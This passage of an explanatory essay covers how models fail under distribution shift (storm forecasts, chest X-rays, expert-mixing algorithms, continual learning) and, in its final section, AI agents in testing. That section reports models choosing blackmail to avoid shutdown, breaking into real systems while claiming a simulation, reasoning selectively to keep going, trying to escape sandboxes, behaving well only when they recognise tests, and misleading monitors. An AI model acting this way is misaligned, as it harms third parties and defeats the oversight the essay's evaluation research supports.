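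All versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without any strong cyclones couldn't forecast category 5 storms accurately, a weakness that average scores didn't reveal. This version had not learnt from weaker storms how a stronger one would behave. The versions trained without strong storms in only one region had some success forecasting them there, which suggests they had learnt from similar storms in other oceans.

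Later studies of AI weather models found both strengths and weaknesses. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) summarise their result in the title *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. An event can also be unusual without being exceptionally strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models. It did worse on rare paths with a sudden turn, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

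*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of newer models. It tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, which give probabilities for different outcomes, on 178 tropical cyclones. The AI models in operational use improved on the main European physics-based system by a larger margin near cyclones than worldwide, so AI models are not generally weak at forecasting dangerous storms.

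This doesn't contradict the experiment with FourCastNet, because the newer models' training data still included strong cyclones. An event can be extreme for one place and still resemble others in the training data. The evidence for failure is strongest where no comparable event appears anywhere in that data.

### Chest X-rays at another hospital

Good average performance at a new hospital can hide failures for many patients. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. They trained the models on images from four collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a different hospital system.

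Across all the new images, models with higher accuracy on the familiar collections were also more accurate at the new hospital, with a correlation of 0.86. But Salaudeen and colleagues found a group of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, for which the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models with better records tended to do worse on them.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose model A classifies 70% of this large group correctly and 60% of the remaining images. Model B, which has the better record, classifies 68% of the large group correctly and 90% of the rest. Model B is more accurate overall, by about 73% to 68%, although it is worse on more than three quarters of the images.

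MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or with disorders of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs.

Salaudeen and colleagues searched for images that would make the correlation as low as possible, so we should expect the search itself to produce some negative correlation. To guard against this, they chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. Random groups of images showed a strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern.

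The same search found much smaller groups in some other collections. For drawings and photographs of everyday objects, it could select only 6% of the new images before the correlation rose above −0.3, compared with about half of the comments in a test of detecting abusive comments online. The search also required correct answers for the new cases. A hospital about to adopt a model doesn't yet have those answers for its own patients, and it can't tell from the model's overall record which patients the model will serve badly.

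## How can a learner adapt without discarding what it knows?

Unlike the hospital, the forecaster soon gets the correct answers and can use them to update her model as conditions change. She has to decide how much weight to give older data, which make her estimates steadier but may describe conditions that no longer exist.

### Long and short windows

Suppose a town's demand averages 100 units a day, and single days vary independently around that with a standard deviation of 10 units. The forecaster estimates the average from the last n days, so her typical error is 10/√n. That is 1 unit with a window of 100 days and 5 units with a window of four. Then a new factory raises the average to 120. The table gives her typical error (the root mean square) with each window:

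| Days since the jump | 4-day window | 100-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 19.2 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 76 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The short window is better for 75 days after the jump, and the long one is better at all other times.

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) proves a general version of this trade-off. When a learner uses a window of the last r cases, its error limit adds a term proportional to 1/√r to a term for the largest difference between today's environment and any earlier one in the window. If the town's demand instead rose steadily by 0.1 units a day, the sum 10/√r + 0.1r would be smallest at about 14 days. The algorithm chooses r from the data without knowing how fast the environment changes, and its error limit is within a constant factor of the limit for the best r.

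The forecaster can also use several windows at once. In an experiment in *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026), a model with a window of 2,000 cases adapted more slowly after a change than one with a window of 100, but ended up more accurate. The method therefore combines models with windows of 1,000 to 3,000 cases.

### Prediction with expert advice

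To combine models, the forecaster needs a rule for how far to trust each one. Learning theorists call the models "experts", and Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, analyse a standard rule for losses between 0 and 1:

1. Give each of the N models a weight of 1/N.
2. Each evening, forecast the weighted average of the models' forecasts.
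3. When the true demand arrives, work out each model's loss ℓ and multiply its weight by e^(−ηℓ), where η sets how strongly the weights respond.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

After T days, with the best choice of η, the regret compared with the best single model is at most

√(T ln N / 2).

For 100 models and 1,000 days, η should be about 0.19 and the regret is at most 48, or 0.048 a day.

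The proof follows the total weight, leaving out the rescaling. The total starts at 1 and must end no lower than the best model's own weight, which is e^(−ηL)/N if that model's losses add up to L. Each day, the total is multiplied by at most e^(−ηm + η²/8), where m is the weighted average of that day's losses. Putting the two facts together limits the regret to ln N/η + ηT/8, and η = √(8 ln N / T) makes this smallest. (For common losses, such as the size of the error, the averaged forecast never loses more than m.)

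The limit on the daily multiplier comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which failed earlier when the source of the data changed. It works here because the probabilities in it are the weights, which the forecaster sets. The guarantee therefore holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent. The limit on regret also rises slowly as models are added, from 48 with 100 models to 68 with 10,000.

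*Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) explains why always using the model with the lowest total loss so far can go wrong. If two models take turns being right, the one that has just moved ahead can be the one that fails next. The forecaster is then wrong almost every day, while each model is wrong only half the time, so her regret is about T/2, or 500 over 1,000 days. With the weighted average, it would be at most 19. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), no method can improve on a regret that grows like √(T ln N) in the worst case, though simpler methods can do much better in easier cases.

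### When the best single model is poor

A small regret is of little use if the best single model forecasts badly. Suppose one of the forecaster's 100 models describes towns with gas heating and another describes towns with heat pumps. The gas model loses 0.05 a day for 500 days, then 0.45 a day for the next 500, after households switch to heat pumps. The heat-pump model loses 0.45 a day before the switch and 0.05 a day after it. The other 98 models lose 0.5 every day.

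Over the 1,000 days, the gas and heat-pump models each lose 250, so the guarantee caps the forecaster's loss at 298. Using the right model in each period would have lost only 50. By day 500, the heat-pump model's weight has fallen to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the gas model's, and it takes the remaining 500 days to catch up. So the weighted average forecasts badly for more than a year after the change while staying within the guarantee.

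Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this problem with a rule called fixed share. After each day's update, every weight w becomes

(1 − α)w + α/N,

where α is a small number. If α is 0.001 and there are 100 models, no weight can fall below 0.00001. With η set to 0.37, the best value for one change, the heat-pump model overtakes the gas model about 60 days after the switch instead of 500.

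The forecaster can now compare herself with someone who changes models k times and always picks the best ones. By Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' theorem, with the best α and η, her regret is at most about

√((T/2) × ((k + 1) ln N + k ln((T − 1)/k) + k)).

For 100 models and 1,000 days, this is 48 with no change of model, 93 with one and 172 with five. In the heating example, the forecaster would lose at most 50 + 93 = 143. But the best α and η depend on the number of changes, which she has to guess. If she expects many changes and none comes, she keeps giving weight to poor models.

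The extra loss from a change resembles a description length. When the loss is the number of bits needed to encode the outcomes, Herbster and Warmuth's limit no longer grows with √T. One change among 100 models over 1,000 days then adds at most about 25 bits, compared with about 23 bits to write down the two models and the date of the change. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) treats fixed share as a compression code, and notes that with α = 0 it becomes an ordinary Bayesian mixture, the type of average that Solomonoff's predictor uses.

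Sometimes old conditions return, as when a town's factory closes and reopens. Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, give extra weight to models that did well in the past, so that they recover faster than models that never did. Their guarantee is better than that of fixed share only when there are many models. For ten changes back and forth between two models over 1,000 days, the guarantee is at most 181 extra bits with 10,000 models, compared with 227 for fixed share. With only 100 models, it is 168, compared with 154 for fixed share.

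### Narrow models in reserve

Fixed share can bring back only models that the forecaster has kept. Replacing her 50 tables with one formula saved 9,200 bits, but it removed models that a change might have made useful. Suppose one town had electric heating from the start. Its table was useless for the other towns while they burned gas. Once they install heat pumps, its entries for cold days, scaled to each town's size, may be the best forecasts available. Keeping that table takes 200 bits, but she doesn't know in advance which table she will need, and keeping them all gives up the saving.

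France's first COVID-19 lockdown provides a real case. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested a range of models on national demand. Their usual model adds up the effects of temperature, the calendar and recent demand. When the lockdown began, weekday demand came to resemble Saturday demand, so they added a version of the usual model that treated every day as a Saturday. The table shows average percentage errors:

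| Model | 1 September to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Every day a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted mix without the Saturday model | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Weighted mix with the Saturday model | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The Saturday model was worse than the usual one in every period, but in the first month it reduced the mix's error by about a sixth. It forecast too little demand while the other models forecast too much, so their errors partly cancelled out. By the second period the other models had adapted, and the Saturday model no longer helped.

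Keeping only models with good records would have ruled out the Saturday model. But Obst and colleagues added it by hand after seeing how demand had changed, so the result doesn't show that an automatic rule would have included it in time. The Saturday model took almost no extra memory because it was the usual model with one input fixed. A general model can therefore provide some of its own backup models, if someone knows which input to change.

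A reserve doesn't need a separate model for every place, either. *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models* (2023) combines a few adaptive models to forecast many local series, and reports good results during the same lockdown. The variety of models seems to matter more than their number. In a forecasting competition in early 2021, *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) reports an average error of 10.9 megawatts for a mix of 28 models of four types, compared with 11.2 for the best single model. A mix of seven versions of a linear model had an error of 11.4, slightly worse than the best of the seven.

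### Detecting a change

The forecaster can also adjust one model instead of keeping many. Obst and colleagues froze the shapes of the usual model's effects and updated only a multiplier for each, which left few numbers to re-estimate. This reduced the error in the first month of lockdown from 4.83% to 3.66%. When they also marked the date of the lockdown and let the multipliers change freely on that day, the error fell to 2.73%.

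The date of a change is often unknown, and then a detector has to find it from the model's errors. Suppose the forecaster's formula misses on 10% of days, and a change would raise this to 30%. She checks it every ten days and raises an alarm if there are too many misses:

| Misses in ten days that trigger an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|
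| 3 | 142 days | 16 days |
| 4 | 781 days | 29 days |
| 5 | 6,116 days | 67 days |

The delays assume that the change comes at the start of a ten-day period and that misses are independent. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The right choice depends on whether an unnecessary retraining is worse than a few extra weeks of bad forecasts.

The length of the period, or window, matters too. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) warns that small windows can cause false alarms, while large ones can miss changes and make it hard to tell when they happened. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) adds that small windows may miss gradual changes. Some detectors therefore adjust the window's length as data arrive.

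### Networks that stop learning

After an alarm, someone has to retrain the model. The most common approach for large neural networks has been to discard the old network and train a new one on old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars. Continuing to train the old network would be cheaper, but Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that networks trained this way can gradually lose their ability to learn.

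In one experiment, image classifiers learned a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of new images correctly. By the 2,000th, they did about as well as a linear model, which has no hidden layers, or worse. This decline differs from forgetting, because each test covered the task the network had just trained on.

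In another experiment, a network learnt to recognise 100 kinds of object, five more at a time, while still training on the old ones. Its earlier training helped at first. After 40 kinds, it became less accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images, and by the end the gap was 5%. Many of its artificial neurons had become almost permanently inactive.

Dohare and colleagues prevented the loss by continually resetting a tiny share of little-used units to random starting values. Like fixed share, this gives up a little current performance to stay able to adapt later. A penalty on large parameters, similar to the weight decay used in grokking experiments, also helped in many cases. The networks were small by today's standards because repeating such long experiments with large language models would have cost far too much.

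### Updating language models without forgetting

Training a language model on a new task can damage what it learnt before, a familiar problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found out more about when this happens and how to limit it.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a language model mathematics, science and the use of software tools. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. When both methods reached the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning had damaged the model's other abilities less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the same difference.

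How much a model forgets seems to depend on how far training moves its answers from its original ones. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance on the new task alone, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. A curve relating forgetting to this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network and 71% in language models. They also trained the small network by supervised learning on correct answers chosen to require the least change. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the distance matters more than the training method.

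Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which isn't always available. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, instead used a model as its own teacher. The teacher copy gets a worked example with each question. The student copy gets only the question, writes an answer, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each word of it. A 7-billion-parameter model learnt three skills in turn this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. After training on news of natural disasters from 2025, it answered 89% of questions about them fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning.

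The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and the model still forgets some of what it knew. The method also depends on how well the model learns from examples, and a version with 3 billion parameters did worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes failures of related methods in models that write out their reasoning.

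Another approach is to mix old data into the new training, much as the hippocampus may replay old experiences to the neocortex. According to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026), this is widely used and often effective. The original data may be secret or too large to keep, but Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that a model can generate a substitute. Before new training starts, they let the model write text freely. They then minimise

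L_new + λ L_replay,

where L_new is the loss on the new task, L_replay measures how much the model's predictions on its own earlier text have changed, and λ sets the balance. This almost eliminated forgetting when they taught a model with about a billion parameters to write code in a language for designing computer chips.

Replay works only if the model has room for new information. Marek and colleagues trained two copies of a model with 6 million parameters, one on 20 tokens of text per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then trained both further on Spanish with replay. The first improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could improve its Spanish only by losing some English. A small model that already stores a lot of knowledge takes little compute to run, but it has little spare capacity when the world changes. All the models in these experiments were far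 smaller than today's leading ones.

Engineers can also add capacity. In *CRAFT*, Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026) leave a language model's parameters unchanged and train small additions that alter its internal activity. Similar tasks share an addition, and each task also has a small private addition that later tasks can't overwrite. The private additions resemble the forecaster's separate table for the ski resort.

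Methods of this kind can also save money in industry. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on Bosch data from a five-year period in which 25 product configurations entered production. Continual learning predicted maintenance needs better than ordinary fine-tuning or a separate model for each configuration, and reduced cost-related measures by more than 40%.

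At Bosch, the older configurations were still in production, so it made sense to preserve what the model had learnt about them. But if households replace gas heating with heat pumps, replaying old winters would preserve an outdated response to cold weather in the forecaster's model. She should replay only the patterns that still hold, such as the effect of holidays, and she needs new demand figures to identify them.

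## What does good behaviour in testing show about an AI agent in use?

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task by running programs, using websites or sending messages. Its mistakes can do damage before anyone notices them, whereas a bad demand forecast usually costs little and the forecaster learns of it the next day. Developers therefore test agents before releasing them. But tests and real use are different environments, so developers have to ask how much of an agent's good behaviour in tests will carry over. In new conditions, an agent can remain skilled but pursue a different aim.

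### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Its skill at getting past obstacles had carried over, but it was not pursuing the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In a capability failure, the agent would instead die or get stuck.

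In every training level, the coin had been at the right-hand end, so the agent's performance in those levels could not show whether it had learnt to get the coin or to reach that end. As with other shortcuts, more training data of the same kind doesn't help. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and found the same problem.

Moving the coin does not always make the problem obvious either, because an agent running to the end will pick up many coins that happen to lie in its path. In the 2023 experiment, the agent got the coin in 59% of the altered levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

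More varied training helped. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when researchers placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learnt to find coins anywhere in a level. The training levels did not have to cover every coin position, as long as they separated getting the coin from reaching the end of the level.

### Training on the test or on the reasons

Language models raise the same question on a larger scale. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes chose seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

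| Additional training | Tokens of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas, with reasons | 3 million | about 1% |

The first training set contained only good choices in situations very like the test, but it helped just a little. Adding reasons helped much more. In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the model only talks to them, whereas in the test the model itself has to act. Despite this considerable difference, the advice data worked as well as 28 times as much text resembling the test.

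The advice data differed from the test, but that difference alone did not make harmful choices much rarer. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, barely lower than with no additional training.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not improve the results of this audit, while the model trained on the advice data had the best overall score of those they compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas before releasing it, almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.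 Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a similar worry about published alignment scores, since outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of documents about badly behaved AIs tended to disappear after the model learnt to reason, and that documents about well-behaved AIs made no substantial difference in realistic tests. The results may differ because Kutasov and colleagues'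 later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents.

Documents can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on different descriptions of how they should behave, then trained both on the same examples of good behaviour. The models learned different values, so, as with the coin, the examples alone did not determine the aim.

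Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads this work at Anthropic, where Kutasov and colleagues did theirs. The two accounts are compatible because *Teaching Claude Why* shows that some training carries over much further than other training, not that most training carries over, and its experiments were mostly on small and medium-sized models.

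### Simulations that turned out to be real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which a mismatch between test and reality had caused harm. Claude models were doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

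In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have mistaken real targets for part of the simulation. It withdrew this interpretation in its September assessment, and now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. But when researchers showed the evidence to other copies of the model piece by piece, without the earlier context, these copies were much more likely to take it as a sign that the system was real. When the researchers edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but still went ahead, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing,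 and Anthropic calls this biased reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In reruns started from points in the incident, it engaged with the company's system 69% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate (67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and an explicit prohibition reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, so a test of whether it behaves well towards real systems would have missed the deciding factor.

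Training may have contributed, because many of Claude's training environments are simulations, where "this isn't real" was usually correct. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model used that conclusion to excuse reckless or dishonest actions. Anthropic suggests its models may therefore lean towards this conclusion whenever they are uncertain, although it found no single root cause.

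The tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of them had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was simulated or real. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on some impossible tasks, rewarding it for accepting failure. In the alignment tests of the time, a version trained without these tasks did only slightly worse, within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the version without them more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably made the model less safe.

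A search of 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing, found no other incident as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, so the average rate was about one in 69 million. But presumably very few of those transcripts combined internet access with an impossible task, just as few of the driverless vehicle's miles were hard ones. When Anthropic simulated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. This figure may be too high because the program running the simulation tried to provoke misbehaviour. In every harmful run, the model also correctly wrote that something about the situation was fake.

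In a separate exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Anthropic's safeguards for generally released models were switched off, so neither figure is an estimate for ordinary customers.

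### When a model recognises a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will produce the same test record as one that behaves well everywhere. This became a practical problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that the model's misalignment rate on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. A talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains that the model had become much better at telling when someone was testing it. As part of their audit, Anthropic's researchers then altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to treat a situation as a test.

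An invented example shows how much it can matter whether an agent recognises tests. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new agent is unsafe. An unsafe agent would do something harmful in 5% of risky situations, and a safe agent never would. The new agent then passes 100 tests. If it can't recognise tests, it had only a 0.6% chance of passing them all if it was unsafe, so the probability that it is unsafe falls below 0.1%.

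Now suppose that an unsafe agent would recognise 95% of the tests and behave well in those. It would have a 78% chance of passing all 100, so the probability that the agent is unsafe falls only to 8%. The 100 tests provide about as much evidence as five that the agent could not recognise. The assessor also needs to know what share of the tests an unsafe agent would recognise, which is difficult to measure.

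Researchers often look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model, show the limits of this method. The card for Mythos 5 includes evidence that models do not always write down everything that influences them. According to the card for Mythos 5.2, which Lindsey cites, that model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. It may therefore also be able to recognise a test without writing that it has done so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

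Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In the simulated security exercises, models took severely harmful actions only when they considered the situation fake, so they might have behaved better in one they believed was real. But the original incidents show that a model can also mistake a real situation for a fake one.

A clean record is also weaker evidence if failures go unnoticed. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, itself a language model, on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar problem in ordinary work, where AIs sometimes write reports that mislead AI reviewers into accepting results that were not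 achieved. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating.

### Safe because of limited ability

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment very low but not fully negligible. A year later, in its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out this increase.

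The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report.

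This reason for confidence gets weaker as models improve. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe will have a clean record whether or not it is well aligned, and whether or not the safeguards work. Similarly, Ariane 4's flights could not reveal the fault that destroyed Ariane 5. Once a model can cause a catastrophe, its predecessors' records are little evidence of whether it would, and developers need direct evidence about its behaviour and the safeguards.

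That point may be close in some areas. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's argument also relies partly on experience with earlier models. This is reasonable only if each new model is probably no worse than the last, but a new model is sometimes worse. On Anthropic's test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, its successor Mythos 5 about 4, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

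### What varied tests and gradual release add

Developers accept that no set of tests covers every situation, but argue that varied tests still provide useful evidence. In the September assessment, the same eight models took both the simulated security exercise and coding tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
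|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero, though eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but acted harmfully in a third of the security exercises, so the sandbox test alone would have given a misleading picture of it. Adding a second kind of test can therefore reveal much more than repeating the first.

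Developers can also check whether a test can catch a bad model. In a third scenario, based on a real attack involving another company's AI, none of the eight models carried out the simulated attack. By itself, this might only mean that the test was too easy to pass. But a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating carried out the attack in 38% of runs, so the test can detect at least that kind of misalignment. In January 2026, Anthropic also described audits that can catch a model that sabotages work openly, though a model that hides its sabotage would be a more demanding check. It also described more realistic and varied scenarios that are harder to recognise as tests.

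Varied training seems to help for similar reasons. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to training conversations about harmful requests. The tools were not useful for the requests, yet the model improved faster on the dilemmas in which it had to act as an agent.

Gradual release provides another kind of evidence. A developer can let its own staff use a model first, then a limited group of customers, and widen access if nothing goes wrong. Each stage adds to the model's record in real use, where a model that behaves well only in tests is more likely to be exposed. But the early stages cover only the tasks that early users happen to set. Someone also has to notice the failures before access widens, which can take a long time. The incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find the transcripts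 that revealed it until August.
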